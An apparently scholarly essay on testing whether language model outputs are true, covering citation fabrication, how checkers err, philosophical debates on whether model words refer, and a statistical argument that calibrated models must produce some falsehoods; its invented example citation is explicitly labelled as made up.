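# Testing whether language model outputs match the world, and how reliable the tests are

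## Form, reference, truth and support

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It receives some text (a question, an instruction, half a paragraph), computes which words are likely to come next, picks one, and repeats. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe language models as systems trained to capture the statistical distribution of word sequences in a collection of texts, which can then generate new text from the same distribution. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that have been trained further to answer questions and follow instructions.

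A language model's output is nearly always grammatical and often true. Sometimes it is false and its good form hides the error, as in a biography with the wrong dates, a medical record with a number in the right field that nobody measured, or a citation to a paper that nobody wrote. Invented citations have become an administrative problem in science. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) reports that the chairs of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, assembled a queue of more than 600 submissions to reject over fabricated citations. Researchers have built many checks that compare the output with something outside it. These checks are informative, but they also make mistakes, some of which researchers can measure.

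In the narrow sense, "structured output" is text that follows a required form, such as a citation or a data record. For example, in a prompt for grading single sentences from summaries, *Averaging Bias* (2026) requires the reply to be one line of JSON (a common format made of named fields and values) with a field called "faithful" and a value of 0 or 1. A schema is a formal description of the fields a record must have and the type of value that goes in each. In the wide sense, structured output is any well-formed and coherent set of statements, such as an argument or a history with consistent dates. Structural competence is the ability to produce correct form and correct relations among expressions, including grammar, format, inference and consistency.

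An output can have four properties that are easy to run together:

- It is well formed when it obeys the rules of its language or format.
- Its terms refer when the names, titles and identifiers in it stand for things that exist.
- It is true when things are as it describes them.
- A given source supports it when the source backs it, whether or not the source is right.

Of form, reference, truth and support, only form is something a checker can settle from the output alone. Reference is the relation between an expression and the thing it stands for. Here, "citation" means an entry in a bibliography, which many authors also call a reference. Referential accuracy, which combines reference and truth, is the degree to which an output names real things and describes them truly.

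### One citation, altered one detail at a time

> Wolfe-Simon, F., Blum, J., Kulp, T., and others (2011). A bacterium that can grow by using arsenic instead of phosphorus. *Science*, 332, 1163–1166. DOI: 10.1126/science.1197258

The last item is a digital object identifier, a permanent code that leads to one particular work. The paper is real. *A bacterium that can grow by using arsenic instead of phosphorus* (Wolfe-Simon, Blum and colleagues, 2011) describes GFAJ-1, a bacterial strain from Mono Lake, California. It reports that the strain could substitute arsenic for phosphorus to sustain its growth, and presents evidence of arsenic in its DNA and proteins.

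A citation can be true or false, field by field, even though it isn't a sentence. It implies that a work with this title exists, that the listed people wrote it, that the named journal published it in the given year, and that the code leads to it. Every field in the citation above is correct.

If the year is changed to 2014, the citation keeps its form and still refers to the same paper, since the title, the authors and the code all lead there, but one claim in it is false. Researchers differ on how much that matters. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, would still class the citation as "verifiable", though not as correct in every field. Li and colleagues would class it as "hallucinated", under an error code for wrong years. *CiteAudit* (2026) also treats a wrong year as a hallucination, unless the gap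 is the usual one between a preprint and the final version. The choice can change which checking tool scores best, as it did when Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, re-scored the errors in which a real work has wrong details. A fabricated citation is most safely defined as one for which no matching work can be found, and readers of a fabrication rate should check whether it also counts real works with wrong details.

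If we restore the year and change the identifier to 10.1126/science.1218455, the new identifier is also genuine, but it leads to "GFAJ-1 Is an Arsenate-Resistant, Phosphate-Dependent Organism", which Tobias Erb and colleagues published in the same journal in 2012 and which contradicts the first paper. A reader would then find a different paper depending on whether they searched for the title or followed the identifier. Models do produce such mixtures. Topaz and colleagues received the exact title of a study on cardiovascular fat tissue with the index number of an orthodontics paper, and an immunotherapy title with the identifier of an economics paper. *Testing Our Foundations*, an audit of citations in computing education research, found a related mixture, a real title with invented authors.

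An invented paper can look like this:

> Hallberg, T., Nair, S., and Okoye, D. (2013). A bacterium that can grow by using selenium instead of sulfur. *Science*, 341, 402–405.

The citation's format is faultless and its topic is plausible. The journal name refers to a real journal, *Science*, which is part of why the citation looks convincing. But the cited paper does not exist, so there is no publication year for the citation to get right or wrong. Li and colleagues call such entries "citation-shaped", and checking their form will not expose them.

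In the remaining case, the original citation is correct in every field without any alteration, but most of the scientists who have looked into the paper's main claim reject it. Several research groups failed to replicate the result, according to Ramakrishnan (2025), in *A science journal pulled a controversial study about a bizarre life form*. A later study of the same strain, *Signature Arsenic Detoxification Pathways in Halomonas sp. Strain GFAJ-1*, reports that follow-up work found no arsenic in its DNA under the reported conditions. *Science* retracted the paper in July 2025. The editors did not allege fraud, according to Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025). They had widened their criteria to cover papers whose experiments do not support the key conclusions, and in a blog post they attributed the result to contaminated samples.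 Most of the authors signed a letter standing by their data. One of them, Ariel Anbar, told Retraction Watch that they had answered the contamination argument years before and that the real dispute was over interpretation.

So "false" here means false on the weight of the evidence, though the authors disagree. If the critics are right, the claim was already false when it was published, and the retraction changed the paper's standing but not the facts about the bacterium. The citation is correct either way, so a bibliographic check would rightly pass it today. Kim and colleagues state that their own benchmark tests the details of citations, and that checking the claims is a task for methods that analyse full text.

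### Support and truth come apart

Support is a relation between a statement and a source, and it is separate from whether the statement is true. The 2011 paper supports the sentence "GFAJ-1 can build its DNA with arsenic", which is false on present evidence. The same paper does not support "GFAJ-1 can thrive in 200 millimolar arsenate", because its experiments only went up to 40 millimolar, but that sentence is true according to *Signature Arsenic Detoxification Pathways in Halomonas sp. Strain GFAJ-1*.

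The same gap explains much of the confusion over the word "hallucination". Suppose a model is given a passage that lists Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, observe that a researcher working on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher working on general question answering might not, because it is true. Two hallucination rates are therefore hard to compare without knowing which property each one measures.

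The property a user should want depends on the task. Someone who extracts data from clinical notes needs the symptoms that the patient reported, even where they conflict with medical knowledge. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested whether models stick to the source in such cases. They wrote pairs of documents, 940 in all, that differed only in the central claim, which agreed with what the models had learned in one version and conflicted with it in the other. They then asked models to summarize the documents, and another language model graded the summaries. Every model version they tested was less faithful to the conflicting document, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points when the prompt asked for a summary directly. They consider "silent inversion" the most dangerous outcome, where the summary gives the opposite of the source's claim without any signal.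 Such a summary may well be true of the world, but it misinforms the reader about the document. Zahraei and colleagues accept a summary that reports the claim as written and adds a separate, explicit disclaimer, which seems right where a reader needs to know both what the document says and whether it is true.

There are also different kinds of support. The grading prompt in *Averaging Bias* counts a sentence as faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and doubtful cases count as unfaithful. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) uses finer categories. It separates what a document explicitly supports from what merely follows from it, and what contradicts the document from what is fabricated. Sentences supported only by outside knowledge have their own category, which would include the 200 millimolar sentence.

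All this assumes that the output makes a definite claim. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine ants at a picnic whose trails in the sand happen to resemble the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", while Luke, a friend taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. Luke is wrong, because Gödel proved it, but the ants aren't, because their pattern isn't about Peano or anything else. Philosophers dispute whether a model's output is more like Luke's message or the ants' trails.

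Checkers often meet sentences that state no fact, such as the closing line "would you like to learn more?" *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* puts these sentences in a separate category, while the prompt in *Averaging Bias* has the grader mark a bare "In summary," as faithful with low confidence, so the same summary can get different scores for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Hedged statements are also hard to classify. Liu and colleagues exclude "X is likely true" from their definition unless the model gives something falsifiable, such as a 70% probability. They also allow the verdict "unknown" alongside true and false, as for the claim that Freedonia, the fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, has two million inhabitants.

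### What a check consists of

Any check has an output to examine, a standard to compare it with, a rule of comparison, and a checker, which is the person, program or model that applies the rule and gives a verdict. Topaz and colleagues, for example, took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one citation from each, and asked 26 language models to supply it. The supplied citation was the output. The standard was the records in four bibliographic indexes (PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar). The rule required a generated title to score at least 0.90 for similarity with a real one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an identifier to lead to that same paper. For full marks, the journal and year also had to match, and the authors had to be listed in the right order with the right surnames and first initials. The checker was a program, and people reviewed every candidate title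 match.

Each part can fail while the others work. The output may be damaged before anyone checks it. Li and colleagues note that software that extracts citations from PDFs drops entries, cuts author names and titles in the wrong places, and occasionally adds made-up fields. The checker then judges a citation that differs from the one the author or model wrote.

The standard used in a check may be incomplete or wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes papers whose PDF contained a clean citation but whose index record was incomplete or altered, often because of special characters, as in the author name Chesñevar. Topaz and colleagues concede that "fabricated" in their study means that four indexes held no match, so a real work missing from all four could be classed as fabricated. Sources may also conflict when a check uses more than one. Liu and colleagues argue that every evaluation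 relies on a policy for such conflicts, which its designers should make explicit.

A rule of comparison can be too strict or too loose, and the arsenic paper illustrates both. *Comment on "A Bacterium That Can Grow by Using Arsenic Instead of Phosphorus"* (2011) records that the paper appeared online on 2 December 2010 and in print on 3 June 2011. Careful people cite it under either year, so a rule that requires an exact match will flag some correct citations. The similarity score that Topaz and colleagues used can be too loose. It is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two titles. "A bacterium that cannot grow by using arsenic instead of phosphorus" scores about 0.98 against the real title, so it would pass the 0.90 threshold despite having the opposite meaning, and only the manual review could catch it.

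Finally, the checker may misapply the rule even when both the rule and the standard are sound. When Kim and colleagues let language models look up citations in databases, the models tended to flag a citation as soon as one lookup returned no match, though a missing record in one database is weak evidence that a paper doesn't exist.

A checker's detection rate is the share of bad items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of good items it flags. Neither figure means much without the other, since a checker that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate but be useless.

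## Whether a model's words refer to anything

Calling an output false assumes that it makes a claim. Luke's text about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano makes a claim, but the ants' trail doesn't, a contrast Mandelkern and Linzen adapt from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. They conclude that a person can use a word to refer to something without having any substantive true beliefs about it, since Luke's sentence is about Peano even though his one real belief about Peano is mistaken.

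They ask only whether a model's word "Peano" is like Luke's. They leave aside whether the model itself refers to people, as a speaker with someone in mind does.

### The argument from a word's history

Mandelkern and Linzen add details to Luke's story to show that a name does not always refer to whatever fits the information a speaker associates with it, as many philosophers once held. Suppose Luke has heard of Peano only from a one-sentence article, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". That information fits Kurt Gödel. If fit decided reference, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his text would be true. His text is false, so something else must connect the name with Peano.

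Externalists about reference hold that what connects a word to its referent lies at least partly outside the speaker's mind. In Saul Kripke's version, parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. Luke learned the name "Peano" through a chain of speakers that leads back to Peano himself.

Putnam's Twin Earth example makes a similar point about substances. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is XYZ instead of H2O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both believe the same things about what they call "water". Yet the word refers to H2O here and to XYZ there, apparently because the two communities have been using it for different liquids. Putnam adds that ordinary speakers defer to experts, so someone who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false when they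 call an elm a beech.

Applied to language models, the argument has three premises:

1. What a word refers to depends on the history that connects a community's use of the word with a thing. The user needs no experience of the thing and no substantial knowledge of it.
2. The text that a model learns from consists of words with such histories.
3. A model that has learned a word from this text can continue the word's history, as Luke does.

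If all three hold, a model's "Peano" refers to Peano. This would answer the worry that a model's words can't refer because it receives only strings of symbols, since those strings have a history of use whether or not the model has access to it.

The third premise is the doubtful one, and Mandelkern and Linzen say they have no decisive case for it. Their evidence that models belong to our speech community is that models converse in ordinary ways, which is rather weak, since a good imitation would do the same. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to exchange messages through a screen. Most people would probably grant that when Izzy writes "Peano" he refers to Peano, which suggests that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is human and has whatever intentions humans bring to language, and the critics think models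 lack those intentions.

### What a history may leave out

Ostertag points out in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025) that Kripke required more than a causal chain. Each person who picks up a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. In Kripke's example, someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. The owner got the name through talk about the emperor but now uses it for the aardvark.

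Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate this and reply that the intention must be very undemanding, since small children refer to people successfully but can't explain what a speech community is. They leave open whether a model can have even an undemanding intention of this kind, and Ostertag has doubts.

His main objection is that history alone can't explain why a word refers to one thing rather than another. A good explanation has to name a difference between the two. For example, if only one of three people had untreated syphilis, that explains why he, and not the others, developed paresis, a complication of the disease. History can explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to XYZ, because only H2O figures in our use of the word. But every encounter with water was also an encounter with oxygen, so history can't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen.

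Ostertag considers whether deference to chemists could supply the missing difference, since chemists might reserve "water" for pure samples of H2O. But chemists also use "water" for drinking water, and what counts as water in the laboratory varies with the experiment. Someone would have to select the right expert uses, and it is hard to see how to do that without the beliefs and discriminating abilities that the appeal to history was meant to replace.

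I think this is a good objection to the view that history alone settles what a word refers to, for people as much as for models. It is a weaker objection to the claim about models, because human speakers have somehow settled that "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen, and a model might only need to inherit the result. The dispute is then about what inheriting a word requires, and so about intention. Ostertag himself accepts that if models can have referential intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference to the way others use a word, nothing in principle stops models' outputs from referring.

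In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if someone produces them with the right intentions, and that models have no such intentions. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If the audience's interpretation fixed the meaning, her statement would be true, so her intention must have helped determine the meaning.

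They then extend this claim from ambiguous words to all words, because any string of letters could have meant something else under different conventions, and an intention has to select which conventions apply. The intention can be implicit. It is enough that Sita's thought about the animal explains why she used the word.

On their account, models lack even this. Software cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and training then rewards the model for predicting the next one. Nothing in this process shows that the tokens encode language rather than, say, sequences of amino acids. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also claim that "bat" gets the same vector (list of numbers) in both senses. This is true at most of the input stage. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work on BERT, an earlier language model, in which context-sensitive vectors form separate clusters for the different senses of an ambiguous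 word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that a cluster of numbers still needs an interpretation, which seems to me the stronger part of their case.

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models* (2024), reject the externalist view of language itself. As internalists, they explain meaning by what goes on in the mind. On their view, a word works like an instruction to a person's cognitive systems, and reference is something people do with words. A hearer can use a mental model of the world to make sense of "The previous emperor of Kansas is about to announce their new mixtape," even though Kansas has never had an emperor.

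Baggio and Murphy also complain that externalists choose convenient examples. The history of the name "Peano" may lead back to a man, but the history of "democracy" doesn't begin with an object, and "here" needs a speaker with a location. They accept the externalist claim for a narrow class of expressions, such as names and terms for natural kinds, but later conclude that neither models nor their words can refer. I don't see how to reconcile the two statements. The complaint about scope seems right, but it matters less for testing than one might expect, because the words for much of what checkers look up (people, publications, places, substances) fall within the narrow class.

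### Ways to do without a speaker's intention

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a model's internal vectors could have a meaning that doesn't depend on a human interpreter. They compare the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where each symbol is defined only by other symbols.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's answer relies on selection during training. Training strengthens the internal states that help a model meet its objective. When the objective reflects facts about the world, training can favour states that track those facts. If such a state then helps to cause an output, the output is connected to the world without a reader supplying the connection. The clearest case is fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which developers adjust a model toward the answers that people prefer, for instance because they are factually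 correct. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting text alone can have the same effect in limited domains, but they don't claim that models understand anything.

Some of a model's words could therefore get their reference in this way while others do not. The account also depends on what people reward. If raters prefer answers that merely look right, training selects for states that track the raters' impressions, which are a poor guide to the facts on subjects the raters know little about.

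In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), Koch keeps Kripke's account of reference and tries to show that a model can refer even if it has no mental states. His version of Luke is Martha, who first hears of Barack Obama when a conspiracy theorist tells her that he was not born in the United States. She can then ask who Obama is and whether he is still alive, and her questions are about Obama.

Koch distinguishes fixing a name's reference, by pointing at the bearer or describing it, from passing the name on. Models mostly need only the second. He observes that Kripke's condition for passing a name on has a strong and a weak reading. The strong reading requires a person who picks up a name to intend to use it as others do. The weak reading requires only that they not intend to use it differently. In Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark fails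 both, but a system with no intentions passes the weak one.

Koch concludes that models can inherit reference from their training text. But even a program that pasted names from a telephone directory into random sentences would satisfy the weak reading, since it would have no conflicting intentions. Koch's conclusion therefore depends heavily on what Koch calls a "reference-sustaining training mechanism".

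Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025), calls this strategy needlessly controversial. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025), defends the strategy against Green's alternative, which is inspired by J. L. Austin, a philosopher known for his work on what people do with words. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names connect to human chains of communication, but still holds that the model's outputs can have meaning and truth-value.

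With so many views in play, a classification helps. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, follows the philosopher Diego Marconi in separating inferential semantics, which concerns relations among pieces of text, from referential semantics, which concerns relations between text and the world. He finds five positions in the literature:

- Models have syntax and no semantics.
- Models have inferential semantics only. Søgaard places Baggio and Murphy here.
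- Models have both kinds, because their internal representations have a structure similar to that of the things they represent.
- Models have both kinds, because they take part in chains of communication. Mandelkern and Linzen belong here, and so does Koch.
- Models have inferential semantics, but only chatbots, which have learned from human feedback, can refer. Søgaard lists Coelho Mollo and Millière here, although the revised version of their paper also argues for reference without feedback.

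Søgaard defends a sixth position, that internal structure and external history both contribute to reference. Part of his evidence for the role of internal structure is that researchers can extract a bilingual dictionary by aligning the vectors of two languages, without giving the program any translations. He calls the referential semantics this supports "weak" because it relates words to another representation of the world, not to the world itself. Philosophers have objected since the 1920s that structural similarity is too easy to find to determine what anything stands for.

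He argues against the view that only chatbots refer by imagining a model that works so well in dialogue that fine-tuning changes nothing. The original and the chatbot would have exactly the same weights, yet only the chatbot would have referential semantics, which he finds absurd. An externalist needn't agree, because the speakers in the Twin Earth thought experiment are internally alike but refer to different liquids, and two identical models with different pasts would be another such pair.

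Søgaard also thinks that a chain of communication is too weak a requirement. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would still have a causal connection to its training text, and so would count as understanding language. But Søgaard uses "semantics" for both having content and understanding it, and this objection only works against a theory of understanding. Mandelkern and Linzen make a claim about reference, and Luke can refer to Peano while barely understanding who he was.

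### Invented authors, shared names and shifting words

The 2013 selenium paper by Hallberg, Nair and Okoye, cited in the earlier example, is made up and has no author. On the historical account, "Hallberg" has a past as a surname, but no chain leads from this use of it to an author of the paper. Koch allows that a model could introduce a new name by giving a description, and that people could then adopt the name, but "the first author of the selenium paper" describes nobody. If a chemist named T. Hallberg exists, a checker who finds her has probably found a namesake. The name would refer to her only if the model's use of it derived from text about her, in which case the citation would be a false claim about a real person.

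Philosophers have long disagreed about sentences whose subject doesn't exist. Under Bertrand Russell's 1905 analysis, "The first author of the selenium paper is a chemist" is false, while P. F. Strawson argued in 1950 that the question of its truth doesn't arise. A checker can avoid the dispute by rewording the claim. "*Science* published a paper with this title in 2013" is false on either theory, because it only mentions the title and refers to a journal that exists. Searching a bibliographic index tests this kind of claim, so a checker can detect an invented author without a theory of empty names.

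Shared names are harder for externalists to explain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the dominant source of the name in the training text determined its reference, "Muhammad" in a model's message to a customer about his credit score might refer to a famous boxer instead of the customer. If no source dominated, the name might not refer to anyone in particular. In the preprint of their paper, Mandelkern and Linzen concede that a model's ties to many speech communities might make its reference quite indeterminate, but they add that human reference has the same problem on a smaller scale.

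The credit score case is easier to resolve. Koch notes that a chatbot could inherit a name's reference from the user who typed it, and here the chain would run through the conversation to the customer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar exception, at least for context-dependent words like "tall", when an output is "piggy-backing" on the user's prompt. So the harder cases are names that a model brings up unprompted. If it makes a few claims about a "Muhammad" nobody asked about, and the surrounding text fits several people, there may be no answer to which of them the claims are about. A checker who picks one of them should report that choice in the results.

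The meanings of words also change over time and differ between places. "Awful" has changed its meaning, and "boot" can refer to part of a car in Britain but not in Canada. A model's training text contains all these uses, so history alone doesn't determine which one applies. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that only a speaker's intention could. Mandelkern and Linzen would use context. To decide whether "Kim won't eat the kiwi" is about a fruit or a bird, they suggest looking at neighbouring sentences, or at whether the model also gives a high probability to the names of other birds at that point.

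A change in a word's meaning matters to a checker when it affects the verdict. Astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006 to exclude Pluto, so "The solar system has nine planets" is acceptable in the older usage but false in the current one. A model that writes this sentence may have the facts about Pluto right and be following an outdated convention, but an answer key would simply mark the sentence as an error.

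### What follows for testing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that there is nothing in a model's output to be true or false, but they see little problem with testing outputs. If Sita came across an ant trail that looked like her sentence about the bat, she would automatically read it as English, by pretending that a competent speaker had produced it. They call the result "ersatz meaning", and readers give it to model outputs all the time. Someone who asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and is told that a bat is a mammal with the ability to fly, will take "bat" to mean the animal and learn something true.

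Their advice on choosing a reading is less suitable for testers. They recommend the interpretation with the greatest expected benefit for the reader, such as true beliefs or new knowledge, and they take "bat" to mean the animal partly because the other reading would be obviously false. This makes sense for someone who wants to learn from the answer, but a tester who did the same would explain errors away and overstate the model's accuracy. A tester should use the question and the context to decide what ambiguous terms mean before finding out which reading makes the answer correct.

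Baggio and Murphy worry about this dependence on readers. They say that if "Peano taught in Bologna" is false only under users' interpretations, evaluation becomes a contest between interpreters. They want to keep the public practice of judging outputs, and suggest that an output can be about a subject even if the model can't refer to it. A generated summary of research on electrons would then be about electrons, just as if a person had written it, and a checker could mark its statements true or false.

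Coelho Mollo and Millière note that if an output gets its meaning from the model's internal states, which sceptics deny, a human reader can misinterpret it, as people misinterpret each other. The ordinary reading could then be wrong about what the model represented. That would matter to a researcher who studies those states, but much less to someone who wants to know whether the text will mislead its readers, because they will also rely on the ordinary reading.

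None of these authors denies that a reader can take an output as ordinary English and compare it with the facts. Ostertag comes closest, remarking that if outputs don't refer, almost all the generated text we care about is meaningless, but he doesn't argue that readers can't interpret it. The dispute is about whose falsehood a checker has found. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right about models, "Peano taught in Bologna" is the model's own false sentence, just as the text about incompleteness was Luke's. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the model has asserted nothing and that the sentence is false as we read it. Two checkers who disagreed about this could still use the same biography of Peano and mark the same sentence wrong.

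## Why correct structure does not guarantee true content

Marconi (1995), in *On the Structure of Lexical Competence*, divides people's ability to use words into inferential and referential competence, and Søgaard applies the same distinction to models. Inferential competence is knowledge of how words relate to each other, which lets someone conclude from "this is an apple" that it is a fruit. Referential competence is knowledge of how words relate, through perception, to the world. People use it to name an apple on sight or fetch one on request.

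A person can have inferential competence without referential competence, or the reverse. Calzavarini and Lieto, in *The computational modeling of inferential and referential competence*, cite studies of patients with damage to one ability but not the other, in either direction. They add that AI researchers have modelled inference with symbolic networks and statistics of word use, and recognition with neural networks that receive images. A model trained only on text is a neural network that receives no images, so its skill with words is mainly evidence of inferential competence, which is part of structural competence.

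Logic, the theory of reference and statistics each provide an argument that structural competence can't guarantee truth. These arguments prove different things, so they need separate treatment.

### Two capitals swapped

Suppose a schema asks for records with two text fields, "capital" and "country", and a further rule forbids any city or country from appearing twice. Here are two sets of three records:

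| Capital | Country in the correct set | Country in the swapped set |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | France | Italy |
| Rome | Italy | France |
| Madrid | Spain | Spain |

Both sets pass because every record has the right fields with the right type of value, all six names refer to real places, and neither set contradicts itself. But two of the three statements in the swapped set are false. The rules allow six ways of pairing these cities with these countries. One is entirely true, three contain a single true statement, and two contain none. The rules don't distinguish the true pairing from the other five. Valid inference doesn't help either, since it can lead from "Rome is the capital of France" to "Italy's capital is not Rome", which is also false.

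A larger set of statements can expose the swap. If the set also includes the statements that Paris lies on the Seine, that the Seine does not flow through Italy, and that a country's capital lies on a river in that country, then "Paris is the capital of Italy" produces a contradiction. This is how consistency checks find errors. But the contradiction only shows that at least one of the statements is false, and a checker needs some knowledge of geography to tell which. Replacing the statement about Italy with one that puts the Seine there would make the set consistent again.

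Consistency among statements is some evidence that they are true. The more the statements cover, the more details must change to make a falsehood fit, and an accidental error is unlikely to come with all of those changes. The evidence is weaker when the writer is good at making statements fit together. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) argues that training for fluent continuation favours coherence among statements over their correspondence to facts. If that is right, a model that has put Paris in Italy may go on to say that an Italian river runs through it.

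### What structure leaves open about reference

The swapped records are false only if "Paris" refers to Paris and "Rome" to Rome. If each name referred to the other city and every other word kept its meaning, the swapped set would be true and the "correct" set would contain two falsehoods. So the truth of either set depends on what the names refer to, which raises the question of whether structure determines even that.

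Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, raised the problem against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we can know only the structure of the unperceived physical world. On Newman's definition, two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that a relation holds between members of one system exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners in the other. For example, a map with a dot for each person in a group and a line between each pair of acquaintances has the same structure as the group, though the dots and lines needn't resemble people or acquaintance.

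The relation "is the capital of" connects our six places in three separate pairs. Any list of three non-overlapping pairs made from six pieces of cutlery has the same structure, and it also counts as a relation under the definition Russell used. The list Paris–Italy, Rome–France, Madrid–Spain, made from the original six places, has this structure too. Someone who learns only that some relation among six things has this structure has learned nothing except that there are enough things. Newman concluded that Russell's structural knowledge of the world likewise told us only how many objects the world contains.

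Newman thought that anyone who objected that an arbitrary list isn't a "real" relation would have to separate important relations from trivial ones, which is much harder to defend. Russell's letter to Newman of 24 April 1928 is usually read as a concession, but Landini (2017) argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that a crucial "not" is missing from its text.

Hilary Putnam's permutation argument gives structure more to work with. It supposes that we know which sentences of a language are true, and shows that this still doesn't settle what the words refer to. On the small domain of capitals it works like this:

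1. Exchange the referents of two names, so that "Paris" refers to Rome and "Rome" refers to Paris. The other four names stay as they are.
2. Adjust the relation to match, so that "is the capital of" holds for the pairs Rome–France, Paris–Italy and Madrid–Spain, and for no others.

"Paris is the capital of France" is still true, because "Paris" now refers to Rome and the pair Rome–France is on the new list. "Paris is the capital of Italy" is still false, because the pair Rome–Italy isn't on it. The two changes cancel out in every sentence, including those with "not", "and" or "every". So even the full set of true sentences in this small language would fit both interpretations.

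According to PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, an entry in an online index of philosophy, Putnam used such permutations to make "cat" apply to cherries. He used the result to argue against metaphysical realism, which he thought led to the absurd conclusion that reference is this indeterminate. Metaphysical realism is roughly the view that the world is as it is independently of our theories, so even an ideal theory could be false.

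Externalists reply that people have long used "Paris" in their dealings with Paris and not with Rome, so the word's causal history excludes the permuted interpretation. Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is just more theory, and that "cause" can be reinterpreted like any other word. Many critics think this begs the question, and they seem to be right, because externalists appeal to the causal connections themselves and not to a sentence about them. The philosopher David Lewis also thought Putnam's argument fails, but his *Putnam's Paradox* defends a different constraint, that interpretations should favour the more natural divisions among things. This constraint favours the ordinary list, whose pairs share a political relation, over the permuted list, whose pairs have little in common beyond being on it.

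Both replies give good reasons to think that reference is fixed, but they rely on a history or a natural division in the world to fix it, because the structure of the sentences alone doesn't.

None of this undermines checking capitals against a database. The permutation argument leaves every verdict unchanged, because the database and the model's record both use the word "Paris", and if the name referred to Rome in both, they would agree or disagree exactly as before. Swapped records are the kind of error that a lookup finds.

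### How much rich structure can tell

The vectors inside a language model have far more structure than three pairs. Søgaard reasons that if models had learned only syntax or relations among words, researchers couldn't have extracted bilingual dictionaries from them. The match is in the arrangement, meaning which words lie close to which others. The vector for "dog" needn't resemble a dog, or the vector for the German "Hund". Søgaard cites similar alignments between language models and image representations, databases of facts, and measurements of brain activity. He also cites studies in which models performed better the more closely their structure matched that of other languages or of knowledge bases.

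His answer to Newman is that this similarity isn't trivial, because the measure of distance between vectors is fixed in advance and the relations are interpretable. This answer works well for the dictionaries, because the distances on both sides are fixed before anyone looks for a match. A good match is therefore a discovery, and Newman accepted that structure is informative when it belongs to a definite relation. But matching words with things also requires specifying a relation among the things. In the alignments with images, a camera helps specify that relation through its causal contact with what it photographs.

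Even a very good alignment would mostly be evidence about what words refer to, and a model whose "Paris" and "Italy" both refer correctly can still combine them in a false sentence. The alignment could also be good overall while swapping two neighbouring items, such as two European capitals.

### A statistical lower bound on errors

Logic and the theory of reference show that errors are possible but give no reason to expect them. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) gave a statistical reason why a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) generalized the result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by linking the task of producing valid statements to the task of telling them from errors.

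A finite set of plausible statements can be divided into valid statements, V, and errors, E. A base model, which has been trained only to predict text, gives each statement a probability. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the statements in E.

The same model can serve as a classifier. A tester prepares a mixture in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are random picks from E. The classifier accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. The share of the mixture that it gets wrong is err_iiv (for "is it valid"). Kalai and colleagues prove that

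> err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is a measure of miscalibration. To find it, take all the statements that the classifier accepts, and compare the total probability the model gives them with their total probability in the training distribution. δ is the difference.

The proof considers two kinds of classifier mistake. When the classifier accepts errors, the model has given each of them a probability above 1/|E|, which adds directly to the model's error rate. When the classifier rejects valid statements that are common in the training distribution, a model with a small δ must give rejected statements about as much total probability as the training distribution does. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and the rest falls on errors.

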